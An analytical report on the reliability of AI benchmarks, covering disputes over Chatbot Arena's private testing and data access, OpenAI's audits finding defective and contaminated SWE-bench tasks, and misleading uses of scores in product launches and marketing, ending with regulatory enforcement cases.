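Chatbot Arena calculates its ratings from visitors' votes on pairs of unnamed models. The ratings allow comparisons between models that have never been paired. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% of its votes against C. On the site's scale, a 60% share corresponds to a lead of about 70 points, so A should be about 141 points ahead of C and win about 69% of votes against it. This inference works only if visitors keep asking similar kinds of questions and the models have enough opponents in common.

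*The Leaderboard Illusion* covers 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It draws on about 2 million battles (comparisons of two replies), most of them from data the site had released. Those releases leave out the private tests companies run before a launch, so the auditors also collected about 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025. They asked each unnamed model who had made it and attributed the model to a company if its answers consistently named that company. Models can get this wrong, and the auditors acknowledge that some attributions may be mistaken.

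Eight of the 13 auditors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The auditors disclose this and say they became suspicious when the site seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than its proprietary rivals. LMArena, which runs the site and now calls itself Arena, had a reputation to protect when it replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Several of the disagreements are about arithmetic that anyone can check.

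### Private versions before a launch

The auditors counted 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on the site's leaderboard for models that interpret images, for a total of 43. They found none from academic labs. Their sample coincided with the Llama 4 launch, so Meta's lead over other companies may partly reflect timing. LMArena did not contest the count in its point-by-point reply. Its *Celebrating Community Impact* mentions more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

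*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes this as an undisclosed policy that benefited a few preferred companies. LMArena answers that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. The rules were indeed public by April 2024, when the software developer Simon Willison (2024) quoted a passage on his blog that allows companies to test unreleased models under false names. But the passage doesn't mention testing many versions at once, or running 27 tests and publishing one result. LMArena promised in its reply to state explicitly in future that developers may test many versions at once.

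LMArena also denies favouring large companies. It says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. At least four of Cohere's private entries were the auditors' own experiments, and the auditors say Cohere had never tested privately before. The nine tests show that Cohere could get access once it asked, but not that smaller developers knew they could ask. But the auditors' main evidence of favouritism is that companies had unequal numbers of private tests, which would look much the same if large companies had more versions to test.

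LMArena and the auditors also disagree about how many points a developer gains by testing privately. The auditors' two identical copies of a small model were rated 1052 and 1069. LMArena objects that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is noise. That is true, but a developer can still keep the lucky score and discard the unlucky one, which is the auditors' complaint. LMArena also objected that the auditors had left out the margins, and the current version of the paper includes them.

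The auditors also submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each of which did slightly better than the other on some internal benchmarks. The versions received 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them. Their margins of error, about 27 and 20 points, overlap slightly too, but the difference could still be real. If these are the usual 95% margins, the margin for the gap is √(27² + 20²), or about 34 points, which is less than the 38-point gap. That would be borderline evidence that visitors preferred one version, but the auditors say they chose the "extreme ends" of the scores to illustrate the point, so a typical gap was presumably smaller.

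LMArena sees nothing wrong with a company finding out which version of its model people prefer. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, a technology news site, it calls optimising for millions of people's preferences "a positive thing". The technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* is more careful and distinguishes choosing a better model, which it considers part of a benchmark's job, from choosing a lucky score. The distinction is sound, but a version that suits the Arena's visitors is a better product only for customers who want the same things.

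The note also criticises the auditors' simulation, which at the time showed a gain of about 100 points from testing 20 versions. The auditors had drawn the versions' scores from a bell curve whose width they chose, and that width determined the size of the gain. LMArena ran its own simulation with identical versions, starting from real Arena data, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. This is close to the 14 points that basic statistics predict for picking the best of 50.

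The auditors have since rebuilt their simulation to use simulated votes, and the main text now gives about 50 points for 20 versions. That figure still combines luck with real differences between the versions, so LMArena's 11 points is the better estimate of luck alone. Neither simulation can show how much Meta gained, because that depends on how much its 27 versions differed and how it chose among them.

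LMArena adds that the part of a rating due to luck shrinks to nothing as new visitors vote. How quickly it shrinks depends on whether the old votes stay in the calculation. If 3,000 private votes stay, another 3,000 votes would cut an 11-point excess roughly in half, and it would take about 27,000 to cut it to one point. The rating is therefore least reliable just after a launch, which is also when companies want to quote it. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings in their launch announcements.

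### Who receives the data

Every battle also gives a developer a real person's question. Companies that run their models on their own servers can see every question visitors ask those models. Developers whose models ran on someone else's servers often had only the public data or could request 20% of the battles involving their models.

The auditors estimated how much data each kind of model received. "Open-weight" models have parameters that anyone can download, and fully open-source models have more permissive licences. The table adds an average per model, calculated on the assumption that the 119 models in neither open group are proprietary.

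| Kind of model | Number of models | Share of data | Average share per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| Fully open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% |

The auditors and LMArena nearly agree on how much of the leaderboard's data went to open models, although LMArena says the auditors put the share at only 8.8% when it was 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings the auditors' figure to 38.6%. The average proprietary model still got 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight one, a moderate imbalance that may come partly from differences in how long the models stayed on the site.

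The imbalance between companies is larger. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. On their busiest days, individual models from these two companies took part in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. LMArena confirms that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. In the paper that introduced the site, its founders had instead proposed choosing the pairs of models whose comparison would reduce uncertainty the most.

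A model that visitors see less often gets a wider margin of error, but its rating isn't too low on average. So the unequal exposure matters mainly if the data helps companies raise their scores. Repeated questions suggest that it does. Among about 197,000 questions that Cohere received through the site, 7.3% of those from December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close paraphrases. A developer with one month's questions has therefore seen some of the next month's, although over 90% would still be new.

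### Training on Arena conversations

To measure the benefit of training on Arena data, the auditors gave three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters the same amount of training. Samples from Arena battles made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training material, and the rest was a mixture of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. The auditors then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena visitors. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

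| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model went from losing most comparisons to drawing level with Llama. The paper's abstract calls this a relative gain of 112%. LMArena objects that the result doesn't apply to Chatbot Arena, because ArenaHard has a fixed set of questions and no human voters. The objection is correct about the number, since a model that doubles its win rate with GPT-4o as the judge can't be expected to double its share of human votes.

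The auditors defend their use of ArenaHard by noting that its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. But that correlation comes from models that developers built in the ordinary way. It might not hold for a model trained on Arena conversations, which could learn to write answers that GPT-4o rates more highly than people do. Still, it would be surprising if such a large gain on visitors' questions brought no gain in visitors' votes.

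The auditors think the gain counts as teaching to the test because the MMLU scores didn't rise. But there's no reason why practice at answering people's requests should help with MMLU's multiple-choice questions, and the training may have made the model better at conversation in general. To find out, the auditors would have needed to test the model on requests from people who don't use the Arena, such as a company's customers. Their result supports the narrower claim that companies with more Arena data can probably do better on Arena questions.

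### Models that disappear

The site also stops showing older models to visitors. The auditors found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, although LMArena officially listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of the proprietary models, 87.8% of the open-weight ones and 89% of the fully open-source ones.

Retiring models can distort ratings because visitors' questions change over time. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. If a model that was good at Russian left the site in 2023, its rating reflects mostly English questions and may be too low for today's mix. Because each model's rating depends on its opponents' ratings, this error can spread to models still on the site.

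The auditors simulated 2,000 battles among four models, with one kind of task gradually giving way to another. When they retired one model halfway through, the final order changed. In another simulation, the ranking became unreliable when models met only a few of the others. These simulations show that retiring models or limiting their opponents can distort a ranking, but they don't show that either changed the real one. The auditors also gave their invented models unusually lopsided strengths, with one model beating another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second. LMArena did not defend its record-keeping on retired models, and promised to mark them and explain how it retires models.

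### What changed afterwards

*The Leaderboard Illusion* ends with five demands. The table compares them with the site's current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| What the auditors asked for | What Arena does now |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Reports private results only to the developer |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Sets no number and allows as many as its system can handle |
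| Retire equal proportions of open and proprietary models | Has no such quota |
| Show models more evenly | Usually gives public models equal chances, with exceptions |
| List all retired models | Keeps a public list |

Arena has met the demand for a list, made some concessions on exposure and refused the demands that would have hurt its largest users most. At least one model in each battle must be public, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. Visitors may therefore be helping a company test an unreleased model in up to 80% of battles.

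Arena has made other changes that reduce the problems without banning the practice. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2025 it strengthened the filter that limits how often the most common questions count, which removes about 10% of votes. Later that month it adopted an improved weighting scheme that gives less weight to the most frequent pairings. This corrects for uneven exposure. It also widened the margins of error, so more models now share a rank.

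Since September 2025, LMArena has labeled privately tested models "preliminary" until they receive enough votes after release. This is stricter than its original offer, which applied only if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. But LMArena doesn't specify in its rules how many new votes are enough or whether the old votes still count. If they do, part of the score gained by luck remains after the label is removed.

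Arena also removes a model if the public version differs from the one Arena tested before release, a rule that would cover cases like Llama 4. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Arena entry was a customised model (quoted in Willison, 2025).

LMArena's record on openness is mixed. In its older *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, so that outsiders could recalculate it. The current rules mention only "a fraction of the data", though they still say that anyone can audit the leaderboard. The version dated April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also disclosed that new and leading models might get extra exposure. The current wording is vaguer and refers to adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience".

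The site's finances have changed more than its rules. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in April 2025, the month of the dispute with Cohere's researchers. That September it started selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. The Next Web reported that these sales had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so the income could fall quickly if they went elsewhere. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October.

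Arena therefore earns its money partly from companies that it ranks. This gives it an incentive not to limit private testing strictly, because a strict limit would annoy the developers who test the most, and they are likely to be among its best customers. There's no evidence that a paying customer has bought a better position, and an obviously rigged leaderboard would soon lose most of its value.

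### How SWE-bench grades a patch

The problems with SWE-bench are in its questions and marking, whereas private versions and unequal data are problems in how an organisation runs a leaderboard. Researchers released the benchmark in 2023 to test whether models can repair real software. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects, where somebody reported a problem and a programmer later fixed it. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code).

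One task uses a bug report about Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, which accepted usernames ending in an invisible line break. Software applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, for example because Django now rejects such a username. The second group passes on the old code and must still pass, which checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model has no access to the tests and gets credit for a task only if they all pass.

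A patch can solve the reported problem in a SWE-bench task and still fail the tests, because the project's programmers usually wrote those tests to check one particular fix, often after discussing it at length. In 2024, OpenAI hired software engineers to look for such defects in 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each. It kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified, and for the next year and a half companies commonly quoted their scores on it when they released new models.

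### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen by only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or defects in the tasks caused the remaining failures. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any defect they reported.

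They found serious defects in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of all the tasks, the tests required details that a correct patch didn't need. One task is to change a program that draws diagrams of code so that it takes account of type hints, which are programmers' notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The tests try to load a function named "get_annotation", which the report never mentions, so a patch that does the job with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the report didn't request. The report for a mathematics task describes one bug, but the tests cover three because the programmer had fixed all three at once. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous defects.

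The 59.4% defect rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. It picked those because o3 found them difficult, and defective tasks are bound to be common among such tasks. The audit found 82 defective tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, which may have fewer defects of this kind because o3 could solve them reliably.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, so the 82 defective tasks may not limit scores to 83.6%. If they did, a model at 80.9% would have solved nearly every sound task, and there would be almost nothing left to measure. In one of the 31 tasks, the tests required a setting that the report doesn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the setting's name and the approximate version of Django that introduced it.

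OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details from the problem description. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them, so another model checked whether it had done so in the strongest cases, and people reviewed the cases OpenAI published.

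These results establish contamination, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model had memorized. It also reports, without giving figures, that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training. It concludes that higher scores on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real software work. That may be right for the last few points, but it goes too far for the other 80, since a model that can recall a fix when questioned might have been able to write it anyway. OpenAI has stopped reporting its own scores and asked other developers to do the same.

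Unfair tests lower scores by rejecting good patches, while leaked solutions raise them by helping models pass tasks they might not have solved otherwise. These errors don't fully cancel out, because memorization helps most on tasks with unfair tests. A good programmer who has never seen the project can't guess that a function must be named "get_annotation", but a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the name. Near the top of the leaderboard, where the sound tasks no longer separate the models, contamination could determine which model ranks first.

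### The replacement had the same trouble

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's contamination checks had found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. Five months later, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of those tasks were broken.

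This audit started with the whole public set. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks by comparing the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The first review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the set) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%), so "about 30%" is a compromise between the two. Neither review covered tasks that the filter didn't flag.

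As in SWE-bench Verified, many of the defects were tests that were too strict or that checked for requirements missing from the instructions. Some instructions were misleading. Other tasks had tests that checked too little, so incomplete patches could pass. The engineers chose this as the main defect in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Because this defect raises scores, a faulty benchmark can produce scores that are too high or too low even without leaks.

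A model can pass some of the broken tasks. A score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests were the main defect in only about 69 tasks, so at least 36 of the broken tasks it passed had a different main defect. The model may have guessed the hidden requirements in those tasks from the style of the surrounding code, or memorized them.

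The same arithmetic shows that faulty tests can't account for all of the rise in scores. Even if the best model at the end passed all 249 broken tasks, it must also have solved 338 of the 482 sound ones, or 70%. The best model eight months earlier passed about 170 tasks altogether, so it solved at most 35% of the sound ones. The success rate on sound tasks therefore at least doubled. Leaks could account for part of that increase, but OpenAI's second audit didn't measure them.

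OpenAI has a stake in these audits. It created SWE-bench Verified, competes on both benchmarks and chooses which scores to include in its announcements. But the audits embarrassed OpenAI more than its rivals, because it had to withdraw its support for a benchmark it had made and then for one it had recommended. Other engineers can also check the examples it published from SWE-bench Verified, because they come from public projects.

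### An audit trail for every score

Outsiders can't check the totals, however. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task for either benchmark. Without a list of the broken tasks, outsiders can't remove them and recalculate the scores, or tell whether the models would keep their order. For the best model on SWE-Bench Pro, they can work out only that it solved between 70% and 100% of the tasks the engineers considered sound.

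Ganhotra proposes a rule for such cases, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a ranking would have to report how people reviewed the tasks, which tasks they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what precautions guard against leaks and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher would also report a separate score for that part. Ganhotra wants companies to do the same for their own private benchmarks, because outsiders currently have no way to check those scores.

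The second score is the most useful of these disclosures. A developer's score should fall on the cleaner tasks if it had gained mainly from leaks or weak tests, and rise if correct patches had kept failing. The other disclosures help experts but would mean little to most leaderboard readers.

Cost is one objection, since five or six engineers had to look at each suspicious task, but OpenAI's experience suggests that the cost is falling. Its agents found fewer broken tasks than the engineers did, though the reviewers' judgments overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases. Secrecy is a more serious problem, because publishing a list of hidden requirements would give away part of the answers to a private benchmark. It does little extra damage when the tests are already public. The makers of a private benchmark could publish the number of defective tasks and both scores, and let an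 outside auditor see the rest.

Chatbot Arena has no fixed tasks to label, so it would need a different kind of audit trail. Readers don't know how many versions of a model a developer tested before choosing one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* asks companies to disclose that number for past and future launches, so that readers could at least estimate how much of a new model's lead might be luck.

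## Product announcements and sales claims that cite benchmark scores

Most people see benchmark scores in launch posts or news stories, without the leaderboard's rules. Critics have collected cases in which a score misled readers, although in most of the cases below the score itself was correct. These reports prove that misleading claims occur but can't show how often, because critics seldom write about fair announcements. Critics also rarely estimate what buyers lost.

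### Better than people

In January 2018, Microsoft and Alibaba each beat a human score on SQuAD, a test of finding answers to questions in Wikipedia paragraphs. Microsoft announced an AI that could answer questions about a document "as well as a person". CNN went further with the headline "Computers are getting better than humans at reading".

SQuAD had two human scores, and the systems had beaten only one of them. Exact match, unlike the more lenient F1, counts an answer only if it is identical to one that a crowdworker gave. The leaderboard showed these figures at the time:

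| | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 82.65 | 88.49 |
| Alibaba | 82.44 | 88.61 |
| People | 82.30 | 91.22 |

Microsoft's lead over people on exact match was about a third of a point, and people were still more than two and a half points ahead on F1. Exact match also gives people no credit for some correct answers, such as "under gravity" where the other workers wrote "gravity". A system trained on tens of thousands of these answers learns where workers usually start and end them. The paragraph also always contained the answer, so the system never had to recognize when one was missing.

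Microsoft's claim was more modest than the coverage of it. In the same announcement, Ming Zhou of Microsoft Research Asia said people were still much better than machines at understanding the complexity and nuance of language.

Three years later, the company made a bolder claim in a January 2021 statement quoted by Raji and colleagues. It said that DeBERTa "surpassing human performance on SuperGLUE marks an important milestone toward general AI". The best DeBERTa entry, which combined several models, averaged 90.3 over the eight SuperGLUE tasks, compared with 89.8 for people.

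People still did better on five of the eight tasks. DeBERTa's overall lead depended on MultiRC, in which a question about a paragraph can have several right answers and the system must judge each candidate answer. One of the task's two metrics gives credit for a question only if every judgment is right, which people managed only about half the time. DeBERTa averaged 76.0 across the two metrics, and people averaged 66.9. On the other seven tasks, people averaged 93.1 and DeBERTa 92.3.

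Microsoft conceded in its announcement that DeBERTa was nowhere near human-level understanding, because people can apply what they learned from one task to a new one with few or no examples. SuperGLUE did not test this ability. The concession is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's claim of a "milestone toward general AI", which is too vague for any score to confirm or refute.

### The Llama 4 launch

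Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 as a model anyone could download. Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That version, which was a different model from the downloadable one, ranked second on Chatbot Arena with that score.

Meta's only hint that the result didn't apply to the freely available model was the word "experimental". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules did not forbid customised entries and that Meta had also labelled its entry experimental there, but that it did not tell readers about this limitation. Users soon noticed the difference between the two versions. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who compared their answers and found that they weren't close.

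LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the entry's battles. The entry's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder. LMArena also added the released model to the leaderboard, where it came 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of versions and had optimised this one for chat. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its vice-president for generative AI, separately said a rumour that Meta had trained on test questions was "simply not true".

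In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* also quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". These remarks may add little to what the launch post had already revealed, because using a chat version for the Arena and the released version for everything else would fit LeCun's description. They don't mention any other benchmark or support the rumour about test questions. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that LeCun was leaving to found his own company, so he had less reason to protect Meta than Al-Dahle did.

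Visitors really did prefer the experimental model's answers, so Interconnects' *Llama 4*, a newsletter article, goes too far in calling the results "fake". But a developer who chose Maverick because of the 1417 score downloaded a different model from the one that received it, which makes Llama 4 the clearest case of a misleading score in a major launch.

### Scores with a warning attached

In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI launched competing models within about a week of each other, and both warned in footnotes that SWE-bench tasks might have leaked into training data.

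Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, up from 53.4% for Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. In a footnote to its launch post, *Claude Opus 4.7*, Anthropic says that its checks found signs of memorisation on some of the problems, and that without those problems, "Opus 4.7's margin of improvement over Opus 4.6 holds".

The footnote defends the comparison with Anthropic's own older model but not the comparison with rivals. In *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro scores*, ddxgz objects that Anthropic published neither the list of flagged problems nor the score without them. Excluding those problems could change the score substantially. On the benchmark's 731 public tasks, a score of 64.3% means 470 solved. If Anthropic had flagged 100 tasks and Opus 4.7 had solved them all, its score on the rest would be 370 out of 631, or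 58.6%.

In *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), OpenAI reported that the model scored 58.6% and described the result as "solving more tasks end-to-end in a single pass than previous models". GPT-5.4 had scored 57.7%, so the improvement is about seven tasks and could easily be chance. Ganhotra points out that the score has an asterisk, which leads to a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization".

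OpenAI was still recommending SWE-Bench Pro to other developers at the time. Its warning also cast doubt on the only coding test in its table on which Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5. Even so, it is better to report a score with a warning than without one, and neither company was required to mention the problem. Ganhotra complains that the companies knew enough to add a footnote but kept reporting the scores.

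### Tests that only the seller can run

OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5% on Expert-SWE, an internal set of coding tasks that would take a person about 20 hours each by OpenAI's median estimate. Outsiders cannot verify these scores, and OpenAI gives none for other companies' models. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI also doesn't explain how it chose or checked the tasks.

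Companies have a good reason to build private tests. The Information explains that public benchmarks tend to leak into training data, and that a private test can measure exactly what a company wants its product to do. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, found that designing Devin to succeed only on SWE-bench would not improve its performance on real tasks. A private test may therefore guide developers better than a public one but still be useless as evidence for a sceptical buyer.

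Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in AI, first used CursorBench to check the quality of its own product. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) describes how Cursor built the benchmark from requests its engineers had made in their daily work, paired with the code they eventually accepted. The instructions are deliberately short and vague to match how programmers talk to an AI assistant. In May 2026, Cursor used the benchmark to promote its own model, Composer 2.5.

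The table shows the results from Cursor's *Composer* product page. The reasoning effort setting controls how much work a model does before it answers.

| Model | Reasoning effort | CursorBench 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | maximum | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | extra high | 64.3% |
| Composer 2.5 | not stated | 63.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | extra high (default) | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | medium (default) | 59.2% |

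Composer 2.5 ranks first when its rivals run at their default settings and third when they run at their highest. Cursor published both sets of figures.

Cursor trained Composer in realistic sessions with its own editor, so the training closely resembled the test. That would be unfair in a general ranking of coding models, but customers can use Composer 2.5 only in Cursor, so they benefit from that training too.

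An outside test gave similar results. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Opus 4.7 scored 67, GPT-5.5 scored 65 and Composer 2.5 scored 63 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, with the two rivals at high effort and in their makers' own software. Composer cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at maximum effort. Because of this independent test, buyers know that Cursor's claim to come close to the leading models for much less money holds up reasonably well.

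Companies also advertise with scores from other companies' private tests. Anthropic's post for Opus 4.7 includes 28 testimonials from early customers, many of which cite scores on the customer's own benchmark. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, wrote that the model was "clearing 70%" on CursorBench. A month later, Cursor's own page listed the same model at 64.8% at most, because the benchmark had moved to a version with harder tasks. Comparing Composer's 63.2% with the 70% in Anthropic's post would therefore suggest a gap of about seven points, although the gap on the same version was 1.6 points.

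Some of the testimonials are ambiguous. Mario Rodriguez of GitHub wrote that Opus 4.7 "lifted resolution by 13%" on a test of 93 tasks. If he meant percentage points, Opus 4.7 solved about 12 more tasks than Opus 4.6. If he meant 13% more tasks than Opus 4.6 solved, the gain is smaller, and readers can't calculate it without Opus 4.6's score.

### One benchmark, several set-ups

Two companies that report scores on the same benchmark may not have run the same test. In the first days of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released new models, and each announcement included a score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE. Datacurve, which made DeepSWE, considers SWE-bench tasks too small and too likely to have leaked, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*.

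| Model | Developer | DeepSWE score at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 75.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 73.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 67.4% |

Meta scored highest in the table and Anthropic scored well below it, but these scores don't show which company had the better coding model. Marie (2026) explains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that the companies used different harnesses and only partly described them. A harness is the software that gives a coding model instructions and tools, limits how long it can run and restarts it after a failure. Marie cites an earlier experiment in which researchers raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points by improving only the harness, a larger difference than the eight-point spread in the table.

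Companies also fill in their rivals' columns with numbers from elsewhere. Google and Meta both state in their notes on methods that rival scores may come from public leaderboards or from the rivals' own announcements. Marie infers that OpenAI did the same, because whole runs of figures in its table match Anthropic's. The result is that one model can have very different scores on what appears to be the same test:

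| Benchmark | Model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench | Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 7.3 points in Anthropic's table and by 3.6 in Meta's. Because this compares only two models, it is weak evidence that rankings stay the same when the set-up changes. Clearly, though, nobody should compare a score from one table with a score from the other.

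Marie doesn't object to quoting a rival's published result, which may be fairer than running the rival's model in an unfamiliar harness. But a company can spend weeks finding the best settings for its new model and then compare it with a rival's old score. Anthropic reports in its footnotes that it raised Opus 4.6's score on CyberGym, a security benchmark, from 66.6 to 73.8 after adjusting its harness. A rival that had copied the old number in good faith would have understated the model's score by about seven points.

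OpenAI was more cautious with one test in the GPT-5.5 post. It reported 98.0% on simulated customer service calls for a telecoms company and left out rivals' scores, because their developers had adjusted the prompts and OpenAI had not. This avoids an unfair comparison, but readers can compare the 98.0% only with GPT-5.4's 92.8%.

### Averages, comparators and other people's work

An accurate benchmark score can mislead buyers if it comes from a different version of the model than the one released, as with Llama 4, or if the models compared had different prompts, test harnesses or amounts of computation. It can also mislead if it is an average that hides weak results, if the seller chose favorable models for comparison, or if the test is unlike the buyer's work.

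Suppose a company buys software to sort its customers' letters, with an advertised accuracy of 95%. Of every 10,000 letters, 500 are in Spanish, and the software sorts 200 of those incorrectly. It also makes 300 mistakes on the other 9,500. Customers who write in Spanish therefore get a wrong result 40% of the time, and everyone else about 3% of the time. Software that got every Spanish letter wrong and all the others right would also score 95%. If the test contained no Spanish, as is the case with GLUE, the weakness wouldn't affect the score. Raji and colleagues cite audits of commercial face recognition that found large accuracy gaps between groups of people, but they give no example of a language product.

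Which comparisons a company highlights matters just as much. OpenAI's post on GPT-5.5 begins with a summary table of nine tests. Eight of them include a score for a Claude or Gemini model, and GPT-5.5 loses to a rival on only one of those eight. The full table at the end of the post has 28 more rows. Sixteen of those include a rival's score, and GPT-5.5 loses on ten of them. OpenAI did publish these results, and some of the tests it left out of the summary are close to saturation. But a reader who stops at the summary will think that GPT-5.5 beats its rivals on nearly every test.

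Meta was also selective about which models it compared with its own. In the Llama 4 post, it compared its largest model, Behemoth, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, although Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro the month before. It also limited one of its claims for Behemoth to "non-reasoning models", a defensible category but one that few buyers use when choosing a model.

The same post cites a test that is unlike the buyer's work. Meta advertised that Llama 4 Scout could take in 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and suggested using it to summarise many documents together. It had trained the model on texts of up to 256,000 tokens, about a fortieth of that length. Its evidence included a "needle in a haystack" test, in which the model has to find one planted item in a long text, a much easier task than summarising many documents. The Interconnects article notes that passing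 this test is seen as necessary for handling long texts but not sufficient.

Microsoft (2026) makes a similar point about SWE-bench to software developers. It says that companies study what makes the benchmark's tasks hard and train their models on those patterns, so the models improve faster at fixing reported bugs in public projects than at, say, building a feature with a customer's internal code. Microsoft concludes that benchmark scores rise faster than real-world results. This explanation is plausible and fits the experiments on practising a test's format, although the size of the gap must differ between buyers.

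### Enforcement

Regulators have acted against a few companies over claims about the accuracy of their AI products. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed that whenever it uses such figures in marketing, it will explain what they mean and how it calculates them.

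In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Workado of making a false claim when it advertised its detector for AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector was only 53% accurate in independent tests on general text, barely better than chance, and that its model had been trained to classify only academic writing. Workado settled, and the final order forbids it to advertise accuracy figures without reliable evidence.

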